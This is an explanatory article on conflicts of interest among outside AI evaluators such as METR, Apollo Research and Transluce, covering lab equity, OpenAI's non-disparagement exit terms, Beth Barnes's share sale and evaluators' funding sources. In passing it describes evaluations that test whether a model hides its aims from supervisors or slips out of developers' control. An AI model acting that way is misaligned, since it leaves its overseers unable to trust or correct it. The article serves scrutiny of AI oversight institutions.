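# How third-party AI evaluators handle conflicts of interest over lab equity, funding and access

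## Outside evaluators, lab equity and conflicts of interest

A third-party AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI company's models or reviews the company's safety claims. These companies, or labs, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Labs also test their own models, but they have a commercial reason to find them ready for release, so governments, customers and the public look to outsiders for a more detached judgement. Many of these outsiders once worked at a lab or take a lab's money, and nearly all need a lab's permission to access its unreleased models.

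### What evaluators do, and what would make them auditors

An evaluator may give a model a set of tasks to measure its abilities, try to break its safeguards, or read a lab's internal risk report and judge whether the evidence supports it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this work assessment and divides it into evaluation, which measures or describes a model or the organisation running it, and verification, which confirms whether a claim is true, such as how much computing power a training run used. An audit is a stricter form of assessment in which the auditor systematically examines a company's records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard. The auditor therefore needs a standard to check against, enough access to check it, and the authority to report the findings.

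Few evaluators of frontier AI have all of that. Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to audit a lab against. They write that each evaluator negotiates its own confidential contract, and that the lab can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest, where an evaluator still relies heavily on information from the company. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

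METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research specialises in tests for deceptive behaviour, such as a model hiding its aims from the people supervising it. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the cost, computing power and abilities of AI systems and runs benchmarks on them. The main government evaluators are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their testing before release has found safety problems that developers then fixed.

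### How staff come to own part of a lab

Labs pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or claims that can turn into shares. One such claim is an option, a right to buy shares at a price fixed in advance. Equity grants vest, or pass into the employee's ownership, over time. At American technology companies, vesting commonly takes four years, with nothing vesting until the first anniversary. If the shares vest monthly after that, someone with a grant of 4,800 shares who left after thirty months would keep 3,000 and lose the rest.

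Vested shares in a private company can be hard to sell because they trade on no exchange and the company usually decides who may buy them. OpenAI (2025) treats any transfer of its equity without its written consent as void, including indirect transfers such as forward contracts, in which a seller agrees today on a sale to complete later. Without that consent, a former employee therefore cannot shed the financial interest by keeping the shares and passing the gains and losses to somebody else. Anthropic (2026) set out a similar rule while it was still private, requiring its board's approval. These terms are ordinary for start-ups, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026), and often come with a right of first refusal, which lets the company buy the shares itself.

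Equity holders mostly wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company arranges. OpenAI held one of about $1.5 billion in 2024, one of $6.6 billion in October 2025 and one of about $7 billion in the summer of 2026, according to a Chinese financial report, 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Former employees could sell in the latest one alongside current staff. OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion to $852 billion between the last two, so a holder might prefer to wait. Anthropic's tender earlier in 2026 was smaller than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, probably in part because staff expected a better price once the company listed.

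Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Its employees could sell 10% of their shares that day, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Most of the remainder fell under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after a listing. Under the prospectus schedule given in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), up to 315 million shares belonging to non-founder directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees could be sold on the first day, more blocks follow from December to February, and the rest are released in steps over the next year. About 5,300 employees reportedly hold $232 billion between them (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*), an average of some $44 million each, though individual holdings surely vary a great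 deal. OpenAI's staff have no public market for their shares yet, but its finance chief told them in August that the company would list in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

People in medicine have had to think hard about conflicts of interest, because drug companies have close ties to the researchers who judge their products. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2009 chapter from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk of a secondary interest having undue influence on judgements about a primary interest. The primary interest is what the professional's work exists to serve. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and the good of a friend. For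 an AI evaluator, the primary interest is an accurate and complete account of what a model can do and how dangerous it is.

That definition requires only a risk of bias. Suppose an evaluator owns shares in a lab and writes a mild report on its newest model. If the shares gave her a reason to soften a finding, she has a conflict of interest, even if she never changed a word. The report suffers from actual bias if she softened a finding because of them. A perceived conflict is an interest that outsiders could reasonably suspect of causing bias, even if it causes none. A colleague's shares might count as one if the colleague had no hand in the report but readers couldn't know that.

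The National Academies dislike the phrase "perceived conflict" because contrasting it with an "actual" conflict implies that nothing is wrong until somebody proves bias, and because it invites accusations from people who know little of the facts. Both complaints are fair, and the remedy is to keep the test of reasonableness strict. The category is still useful because rules on conflicts are meant to protect both the judgement itself and other people's confidence in it, and even a sound report falls short of that purpose if nobody believes it.

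Professionals who are told they have a conflict often reply that money would never sway them. The chapter argues that outsiders can seldom establish a person's motives, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. Money can also influence people without their noticing. Another common reply is that critics should judge the work and ignore the finances, but most readers lack the knowledge to judge it, and those who have it may finish only after the harm is done. Judging an AI evaluation is even harder because some of the evidence is usually confidential, and a lab's non-public information may be redacted from the published version.

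Conflicts also vary in severity. The National Academies judge severity by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's freedom of judgement. Harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it. Conflicts in AI evaluation rate as severe on most of these factors. Evaluators choose the tasks, decide how hard to push a model to show its full ability, and word the conclusions, which may affect whether a lab releases a model to hundreds of millions of people.

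An evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement, a contract not to reveal a company's non-public information, may discover something the public ought to know. Its duty to keep its word then conflicts with its duty to warn. The chapter calls this a conflict of obligation rather than a conflict of interest, because both duties are legitimate and no private gain need be involved. A non-disparagement agreement forbids a person to criticise a company, and selling their shares in the company does not by itself cancel it.

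### How a lab can influence an evaluator

A lab need not intend any of the following as pressure for it to work as pressure.

- Equity: an evaluator's employee, or the employee's spouse, gains when the lab's value rises. The holding may be direct or indirect. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, so anyone with a fund that holds those two companies has a small stake in Anthropic as well.
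- Payment: the lab pays the evaluator for its work. A fee that depends on the result is the crudest case, but a flat fee also gives the evaluator a reason to want the next contract.
- Donations: the lab, or employees whom its shares have made rich, give money to a nonprofit evaluator.
- Free model use: the lab waives its charges, which it normally bills by the token, a small chunk of text. METR takes no money from AI companies but makes significant use of free tokens, both for evaluations and for its other research and engineering.
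- Access: the lab decides who may see unreleased models, internal data or staff, and in what form. Researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to work that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews.
- Personal ties: evaluators and lab staff have often worked together, and some are friends or couples.
- Future jobs: an evaluator may hope to work at the lab one day, and labs pay far more than nonprofits do.

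Equity, personal ties and career hopes affect individuals, while payment, donations, free use and access affect the whole organisation, including colleagues who have never owned a share or met anyone from the lab. Whether payment is a problem at all is disputed. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as they are in older industries. Bias can also come from an evaluator's own political or ideological commitments, which may skew its findings in either direction. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) considers these commitments harder to identify and contain than financial interests.

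### The usual remedies and how far each one reaches

| Remedy | What it involves | Channels it can reach | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divestment | Selling or giving away the financial interest | Equity | Personal ties, career hopes, and whatever the lab provides to the organisation |
| Recusal | Staying out of a decision in which one has an interest | One person's equity, ties and job prospects | Payment, donations, free use and access, which all staff share |
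| Disclosure | Telling readers about the interest | All seven, as information | The interest itself |
| Cooling-off period | Waiting a fixed time before moving between lab and evaluator, or before working on that lab | Personal ties and future jobs | Any equity the person still holds |
| Donation pledge | Promising to give equity, or the money from it, to charity | Equity, in part | The holder's wish for the gift to be large |

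Divestment is the most complete of these remedies where it applies, and Beth Barnes, METR's founder, chose it for her OpenAI equity. But Brundage and colleagues note that former employees of private labs can find it difficult to divest at short notice. The conflict remains in full until the sale is complete. To shed all indirect holdings as well, a person would have to give up ordinary index funds.

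Recusal suits an organisation with enough staff to give the work to someone else. It offers less protection when the person stepping aside leads the organisation, because the colleagues who take over still report to her and probably know what she owns. Disclosure is the least demanding option for the evaluator, and the National Academies regard it as usually necessary but insufficient. Readers who know about a conflict can discount a finding, but they can't tell from the disclosure how much to discount it.

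Cooling-off periods are hard to apply because few people understand frontier models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for evaluators to work inside labs, rejects a blanket ban on people with past connections to them as impractical and undesirable. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in either direction between labs and auditors, but would let a recent lab employee work on a narrow technical part of an audit that someone else leads.

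A donation pledge removes the prospect of personal wealth, which is probably most of what worries outsiders. But the person who made it may still care a lot about how much the chosen charity receives, and that amount rises and falls with the lab's share price. A revocable pledge is an even weaker safeguard because the holder could change her mind.

An evaluator can avoid conflicts of interest over its own funding by refusing the money, as METR does with payments from AI companies and donations from frontier lab employees. It can also pay for its own tokens if its donors give enough. Access is harder to refuse, because without it an evaluator could test only released models and could not see the lab's internal data.

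## Why METR's founder sold her OpenAI equity

Beth Barnes owned equity in OpenAI when she left the company. She sold all of it in 2023 "to minimize real or perceived CoI [conflict of interest] with METR's work". Barnes disclosed the sale in a comment on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write.

METR's founder wrote only that she had sold her OpenAI equity "last year". She was replying to a post of 30 May 2024, and thezvi's newsletter *OpenAI #8* quoted her reply by name that June, so she must have sold in 2023. The evidence for the sale is her own statement, since outsiders can't look up who holds shares in a private company. She would have had little reason to invent it, because OpenAI knew what she owned and could have contradicted her.

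### Why the sale came so late

Barnes added in a footnote that she would have sold sooner, but opportunities to sell came only intermittently. OpenAI did not let her donate the shares, give them to another employee, or put them in a donor-advised fund (a charitable account from which the donor can later recommend grants). In September 2021, still unable to sell, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity.

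OpenAI had held only three tender offers by June 2024, according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2024) reposted: one in mid-2021, one between April and June 2023, and one between November 2023 and March 2024. Former employees could typically sell months after current staff. If Barnes sold through a tender offer, as seems likely, she had to keep the shares for at least a year and a half after her pledge. In at least two of the offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million each, while current staff could sell up to $10 million, according to CNBC figures that thezvi quotes. An evaluator who had left OpenAI with $5 million of shares could not have sold them all in one of those two offers.

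OpenAI has since removed some of these obstacles. In June 2024, after criticism of earlier tender offers that had penalised people who joined competitors, it told staff that current and former employees would take part on equal terms (Fortune, 2024). In November 2025 it let current and former staff donate eligible shares to charity, some 18 months after first telling them to expect a donation round, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025). It bought the shares itself in the 2026 tender offer, so it did not need outside investors, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. Barnes could probably have divested sooner under these rules, though she would still have had to wait for OpenAI to arrange a sale.

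### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Barnes left OpenAI, she also signed a general release, a contract in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer. In it, she promised not to disparage the company. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 on how OpenAI obtained such promises.

OpenAI told departing employees in a separation letter that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units, the form its equity then took. The release barred them for life from criticising the company. It also barred them from revealing its terms, so they could not explain their silence to a new employer or the public. Anyone who broke these promises became liable for any damages the company suffered. In return, OpenAI only let them keep equity they had already earned.

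In two cases that Piper examined, the papers expired after seven days. When one former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat, warning in later letters that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. That would have been almost as bad as losing the shares, because they had no other market.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. But on 10 April 2023 he had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Piper's report describes clauses in those papers that gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. The 2023 round also began that April, so OpenAI had the written power to shut Barnes out of the sale that probably ended her conflict of interest.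 Barnes wrote that it never occurred to her that the company could cancel her equity or stop her from selling it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, even though he expected to forfeit his vested equity after 60 days. OpenAI later restored the equity, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

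On 22 May 2024 OpenAI announced that it was dropping non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from existing clauses, unless OpenAI had promised not to disparage them in return. Barnes received an informal email releasing her from the non-disparagement clause but not from the whole agreement. She was unsure of the email's legal status, since the original contract allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties. She understood from legal advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable.

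Barnes wrote that fear of a financial penalty had never influenced her decisions. Having signed the promise probably had some effect, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements so that labs could trust her with confidential information. Selling her shares did not weaken that motive, since METR still needed the labs' trust. She thought that other pressures, chiefly confidentiality agreements and the informal power of labs, held back more criticism than the clause did.

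### The list of people who might have signed

Barnes was replying to aysja's (2024) *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an attempt to find out who had signed. Using a list of former staff, aysja estimated that over 500 people might have signed, and found only three who had publicly reported their release. At least 12 people on the list worked on AI policy and six on safety evaluations. aysja named nine in senior positions, including METR's head of policy, Apollo Research's head of governance, several officials at the American and British AI safety institutes, and Barnes herself. aysja argued that it was hard to trust such people to evaluate or regulate AI while they had a legal duty to withhold criticism of a leading lab.

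The "canaries" are modelled on statements by companies that feared secret government demands for their customers' data. Such a company would state on its website that it had never received a demand. If one came, it could delete the statement without breaking the order to keep the demand secret. aysja asked former OpenAI employees who were not bound by the promise to say so publicly, so that silence from the others would be stronger evidence that they were bound by it.

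Four of the nine names soon came off the list. Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the UK's institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service said they had not signed, and Barnes said she had recently been released. Painter added that he had never owned OpenAI equity. The corrected version of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* raises the number of people known to have been released to five and removes the counts of policy and evaluation staff. Because three of the nine people originally named had never signed, a job at OpenAI was poor evidence of what someone had agreed to on leaving.

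The contract barred signers from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and others, and aysja took this to cover almost any act that made the company less valuable. On that reading, a harsh evaluation might have breached the contract even if it was entirely true. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the clause was only meant to stop people from stealing business relationships. According to a further correction, dated 1 June, he might be right.

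Silence was also a weak sign that someone was still bound. OpenAI had released Jeremy Schlatter, another former employee, but he noticed that he still had to keep the agreement's existence secret, so he said nothing publicly until OpenAI gave him permission. Piper, who had spoken to many former employees, wrote in the comments that she was confident OpenAI had released nearly everyone whose agreement wasn't mutual, though people who signed before 2019 sometimes had to ask. She guessed that the other evaluators and officials on the list were free too, if they had ever signed. Garrett Baker ran a play-money prediction market on which of the people named were free of the promise. He ruled that Barnes, Painter and Irving were, and traders gave most of the others about a 60% chance of being cleared by the end of the year.

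### Whether silence was a breach of trust

The commenters agreed that OpenAI had behaved badly, but were divided over the people who had signed and then taken jobs in policy or evaluation without mentioning it. One called this a real breach of trust. Another said the accusation was unfair without clear evidence that the promise had affected someone's decisions, since many signers had probably forgotten the clause or were ready to ignore it.

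The reply was that such evidence could hardly exist, because a person who keeps a promise not to criticise OpenAI looks the same from outside as a person with no complaints. A commenter responded with a hypothetical example of what would count. An official makes a bland statement about OpenAI, and it later emerges that she knew of something bad and kept quiet because of the non-disparagement clause, not because of ordinary confidentiality. That would be a fair standard for accusing her of bias, but it is too strict for deciding whether she should have disclosed the agreement, because a conflict of interest requires only a risk of bias.

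Hilton doubted that the promise interfered with most of these jobs. He argued that evaluators and officials already have good reason not to attack companies in public, because doing so would make them look partisan. He later called his first comment unbalanced and wrote that the agreements did more damage the more prominent and credible the signer was. He still maintained that most of these jobs did not involve disparaging a company. Hilton disclosed that he had a financial interest in OpenAI and had been under one of the agreements until recently.

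His argument works better for a civil servant drafting rules than for an evaluator. An evaluator may have to publish a finding that a particular model is dangerous, and a company could call that disparagement. But "breach of trust" seems too harsh for someone who thought the clause was meaningless and would have broken the contract by disclosing it. Barnes thought the clause's strictest reading was meaningless. The organisations that hired these people could have asked every candidate whether any legal obligation limited what they could say about a lab. One commenter similarly proposed that people entering independent leadership positions state clearly that they have no conflicts, including legal obligations.

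The same commenter pointed out that people who sold their equity before taking such a post left the company with fewer ways to retaliate. This mattered in 2024. Late that May, a former employee asked OpenAI whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers, and had not received an answer when CNBC reported the exchange. Exclusion would not affect someone with no shares left. OpenAI could still have sued METR's founder for damages, though, and even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend.

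The commenter added that a consistent policy of divestment would create "weird incentives", but didn't list them. Some are easy to work out. While a new evaluator waits to sell, she needs a favour from the company she is about to judge and therefore has a reason not to annoy it. People who expect a lab's shares to soar may turn down the job, so evaluators would more often be people who think little of the lab's prospects. And an evaluator who has seen a bad result would get the best price by selling just before publishing it. That could be insider trading if the lab's shares are publicly traded. Requiring people to sell before they see any confidential results could avoid the worst of these problems.

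### What a critical finding would cost a shareholder

Suppose, hypothetically, that an evaluator holds $2 million of a lab's shares and is about to publish a finding that will cut the lab's value by 3%. Her shares will lose $60,000 in value, a loss she would not face if she had already sold them. If she still holds them but has pledged 80% to charity, she bears $12,000 of the loss and the charities she chose bear $48,000.

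| The evaluator's position | Her own loss | Her charities' loss | Her need for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the shares, no pledge | $60,000 | $0 | Unchanged |
| Keeps the shares, 80% pledged | $12,000 | $48,000 | Unchanged |
| Has sold the shares | $0 | $0 | Unchanged |

The more she cares about the charities, the less the pledge weakens her incentive. If a dollar for them matters half as much to her as a dollar of her own, the finding still costs her the equivalent of $12,000 plus $24,000, or $36,000. If it matters just as much, the pledge doesn't weaken her incentive at all. Barnes's pledge therefore left part of her conflict of interest in place until she sold her equity.

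OpenAI has far more at stake than METR's founder does. A 3% fall from its $852 billion valuation in the 2026 tender offer would be a loss of about $25.6 billion. The risk of such a loss gives OpenAI a strong reason to be careful about whom it lets test its next model, and an evaluator depends on that permission just as much after selling her shares.

Few evaluations would move a lab's value by 3%, and Barnes did not say how much she owned.

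### Why many lab employees keep their equity

People who work on safety inside labs face a similar choice, and many keep their shares. Some Anthropic employees have defended this in online discussions, mostly by saying that the money can do a great deal of good and that they don't notice it affecting their judgement.

The equity is worth a lot of money. One employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of his to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. By his account, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar of equity that its earlier employees donate, on up to half their equity, and matches later employees one for one on up to a quarter. An employee who turned down the shares would also give up the matching money. A second employee planned to accept equity, though he admitted that the conflict was real. He also wanted the freedom it would bring, including money for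 his family and his own projects.

Selling early can be costly, too. OpenAI's valuation was about $80 billion in May 2024, according to Piper's report. If the invented evaluator had sold her $2 million stake at that price, she would have missed its rise to about $21 million by the 2026 tender offer, ignoring dilution from new shares. With an 80% pledge, more than $15 million of the forgone gain would have gone to charity. But if she had kept the stake, her conflict would have grown just as fast, and the same 3% fall at the later price would have cost her and her charities about $640,000.

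The employee who had pledged half his equity could hardly recall thinking about his shares when he argued for measures that would cost Anthropic money. He thought his social environment distorted his judgement far more than his shares did. He also reasoned that his own holding barely changed his charitable motive for wanting Anthropic to succeed, since colleagues with much larger holdings would support similar causes.

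Others replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, so his failure to remember such thoughts was weak evidence. They also pointed out that the signs of danger in AI are likely to be ambiguous, which makes it easy for honest people to talk themselves into a convenient conclusion. The comparison with social pressure doesn't help his case much either. If friends and colleagues are a larger source of bias, people should guard against their influence too, and giving up the shares would still remove a smaller source.

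Equity can make a warning more persuasive inside a company. A shareholder who urges colleagues to delay a release can tell them that she will lose money too. This works because they know what she owns and what the delay would cost. Outsiders rarely know these things, and many already suspect that labs talk about catastrophe because it is good for business.

The employees' case for keeping their equity is weaker for an evaluator. She can sell her shares and give away the cash, so the charitable argument for keeping them rests only on the matching money and possible later gains. She also writes mainly for outsiders, who can't check her motives.

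Banning equity only for safety staff could backfire within labs. Shares make up a large part of their pay, so a ban that didn't compensate them would cut their pay and push researchers who care about both safety and money towards building more capable models instead. Paying safety staff the same total in cash would avoid this, though they would still have a financial interest in keeping their jobs.

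### A researcher who left before his shares vested

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over fears about the safety of AI, after four months at the company, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He said employees had to stay six months before any shares vested, so he gave up his equity by leaving. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

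Barnes sold shares that were already hers and presumably received the going price, so the sale cost her only what they might have earned later. Coxon got nothing for his. That makes his warning harder to dismiss as marketing for Anthropic, although it doesn't make his forecasts more accurate. He still owns equity in OpenAI, where he used to work, and might profit if his criticism drove customers from Anthropic to its biggest competitor. An evaluator in Coxon's position would still have a conflict of interest when reviewing either company.

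## METR's rules on money from labs and their employees

Beth Barnes's sale ended her financial interest in OpenAI. METR still had to decide whose money it would use to pay its staff, and what to do when other people working on its reports had ties to a lab. Its rules are strict about cash but less strict about free use of models and personal ties.

### Cash and free tokens

METR relies on donations, apart from a small contract to advise the EU's AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Its first large institutional gift came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Other donors include the Pew and Packard foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which is itself an evaluator.

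METR currently says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. In an earlier fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it made the narrower claim that it had not accepted payment from frontier labs for running evaluations. Neither statement commits METR to refusing such money in the future.

The main exception is free tokens, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all supplied. Some of this free use is part of testing a lab's model, and charging the evaluator for it would be odd. But according to the fundraising post, several labs also gave METR ongoing free use for research when it wasn't evaluating anything for them, which is closer to a gift.

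The credits that labs donate to METR can be worth large sums. In *METR DFIR Role*, a hostile commentary on a METR job advert, the security blogger Ottenheimer (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 in credits donated by OpenAI to investigate a single incident involving OpenAI's agents. He also reports that someone with a stolen key used about $600,000 of METR's credits over three weeks before anyone noticed.

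Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that refusing cash while accepting tokens worth millions of dollars may be ethically reasonable but doesn't make METR independent, because tokens are the main product labs sell. METR can't pay salaries with tokens, and Gyges doesn't suspect it of reselling them, but free tokens save it money that it can spend on salaries. Giving METR this benefit also costs a lab less than the tokens' list price.

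### Conflicts among METR's staff

METR promises on its About page to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in the reports they affect. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the part of METR's full policy on deciding whether a conflict matters. Under that passage, staff should write down the full details of any potential conflicts among the people working on a risk assessment, and how those people contributed. They should then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

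This is a sensible test for perceived conflicts because it considers what each person did. A conflict matters more for someone who wrote the conclusions than for someone who fixed software. The test's weakness is that METR's own staff have to imagine an outsider's reaction. They know and trust their colleagues, so they may underestimate how bad a conflict looks to a stranger.

METR published an assessment of Anthropic two weeks before the company's stock market listing in November 2026. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, citing METR's disclosures, that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR had also filled in a checklist from AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. METR correctly answered "No" to the question of whether any evaluation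 staff simultaneously work for the lab or its direct competitors.

METR therefore told readers more than the checklist required. But the evaluator still had a reason to please Anthropic, and a job there could be worth far more than a modest holding of its shares. METR could have removed that influence by assigning the work to someone else, unless nobody else at METR had the right skills.

Past jobs at labs are easier to miss. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited under "Evaluations and infrastructure" in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered OpenAI and three other labs. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's checklist does not mention his former job. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. A former job is not evidence of bias, and METR needs people who know how labs work, but readers could judge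 the report better if they knew which contributors had recently worked at a lab it covered.

In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR acknowledged that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosted some lab staff. Gyges replies that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company being audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and challenges METR to have an accounting firm publicly review its conflicts. Such a review would answer the main objection to METR's test, because someone outside METR would apply the test.

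METR also discloses some of labs' power over its reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and that Anthropic had made no redactions.

Anthropic published its own criteria in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Under these criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The ban on equity is clear and fairly easy to apply, but it would not have covered the evaluator in job talks if that person owned no Anthropic shares. The condition on dependence is harder to apply to an organisation that uses large numbers of free tokens.

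### Donations from lab employees

METR used to accept donations from individual lab employees, subject to some constraints. In the fundraising post, it gave two examples: it excluded senior decision-makers, and employees' donations had to make up less than half of its funding. It listed this policy among its conflicting incentives, alongside free model access.

A ceiling of one half is high, because an evaluator that received 45% of its income from lab employees would have to make deep cuts if they all stopped giving. The ceiling also seems to have applied to all lab employees together, so the staff of a single lab could have supplied nearly half of METR's money.

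METR now says in *Why donate?* that it "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". It gives no reason there for the ban. The words "at the direction of" matter because many wealthy donors give through donor-advised funds, so a ban on direct gifts alone would be easy to get around.

Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, accepts money from lab employees and publishes how much it receives. In 2025 it got 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These donations were all unrestricted.

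| Source of support | METR's earlier position | METR's position now | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from labs | Had taken none for running evaluations | Has accepted no funding from AI companies | Allowed if disclosed; no revenue from labs in 2025 |
| Donations from lab employees | Allowed below half of funding, but not from senior decision-makers | Refused | Allowed; 38% of revenue in 2025 |
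| Free model use or computing credits | Accepted | Accepted | Allowed if disclosed |

An evaluator funded like Transluce has much more reason to worry about offending donors who work at a lab than about the lab's share price. Based on Transluce's figures, if it published a finding that cut Anthropic's value by 3%, and Anthropic employees reduced their donations by the same proportion, it would lose about 1% of its revenue. If the finding angered those donors so much that they all stopped giving, it would lose 32%.

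Many of those donors may want tough evaluations, since people who give to an evaluator presumably think labs need outside scrutiny. Their gifts to Transluce were unrestricted, and Transluce refuses funding that would give a funder editorial control. These are good reasons to doubt that the donors are buying favourable reports. But outsiders can't easily check the donors' motives, and they may also suspect bias against rival labs. For example, Transluce has evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a reader who knew only the funding figures might wonder whether money from Anthropic employees had made the evaluation harsher.

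These questions matter more now that Anthropic's staff can sell shares on the stock market. If they gave 1% of their reported $232 billion stake to AI safety groups, they would donate $2.32 billion. An evaluator with 35 employees, at $500,000 each, would spend $17.5 million a year on staff, so the donation could cover its staff costs for more than 130 years.

Anthropic matches employee donations, so if METR accepted a matched gift, it would also be taking money from Anthropic itself. At the reported three-to-one rate for earlier staff, an employee with the average holding of $44 million in shares could give away $22 million, and Anthropic would add $66 million, three quarters of the total. A ban on employee donations avoids this problem.

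The ban, as worded, may not cover people who have left a lab. A former employee could still hold millions of dollars of the lab's shares, or recommend grants from a donor-advised fund that holds them. Someone who resigned over safety might be especially keen to donate to METR and still profit when the lab's value rose. METR could close this gap by asking large donors what lab equity they hold as well as where they work.

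### Money that passes through foundations

Lab wealth can also reach an evaluator through organisations that have no direct connection with a lab. Gyges traces one such route to METR, starting with Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of AI safety work whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded a programme at RAND, an American research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Open Philanthropy had earlier funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR was spun out.

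Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would go to METR, but admits to having no proof. There is better evidence for the movement of the money than for the alleged understanding. Even without an understanding, some of METR's funding originally came from people who gain when Anthropic does well.

How much this matters depends on how much power those people have over METR. RAND chose to make the grant, and METR has many other donors. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, were also wealthy before they invested in Anthropic, since Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. An evaluator would feel pressure only if it expected the investors' displeasure to affect their foundation's decisions and then RAND's. This seems a much weaker influence than a large donation directly from a lab's staff. It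 would be stronger if most of the field's funders depended on the same few people, because an evaluator that offended them would have trouble finding money elsewhere.

Bak-Coleman is more worried about how such funding looks. He asks how people would feel if investors in BP and Shell financed charities that in turn funded the evaluators of oil companies. He also applies METR's test to its funding, asking whether these connections would reduce a reasonable person's trust. METR wrote the test for staff who work on an assessment, but it makes sense for funders too, because money that supports the whole organisation affects everyone in it.

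Bak-Coleman expects defenders to point out that some investors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Such a transfer has the same limitation as a donation pledge, and it also gives the charity's managers a financial interest in the lab's success.

Donations are harder to trace when they go through pooled funds, which combine gifts from many donors and have a manager who decides which organisations to support. METR receives money from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. If a lab employee gave to such a fund and its manager independently chose METR, METR's ban would probably not apply, because the employee would not have directed the donation. Having a manager choose the recipients provides some protection, because the employee can't threaten METR directly. But if much of a fund's money came from lab employees, its manager might avoid recipients that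 upset those employees.

METR could ask each fund and foundation what share of its money comes from lab equity, and publish the answers. It would not need to refuse all such money. If a fund got 2% of its income from lab employees, its donations would hardly be a concern, but at 60% they would be nearly as worrying as donations from the employees themselves.

### Holden Karnofsky's disclosed interest

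Holden Karnofsky was an unpaid adviser to METR while he was director of AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded. METR disclosed in his profile on its website, *Holden Karnofsky*, that he was married to Anthropic's president and had "a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI via his spouse".

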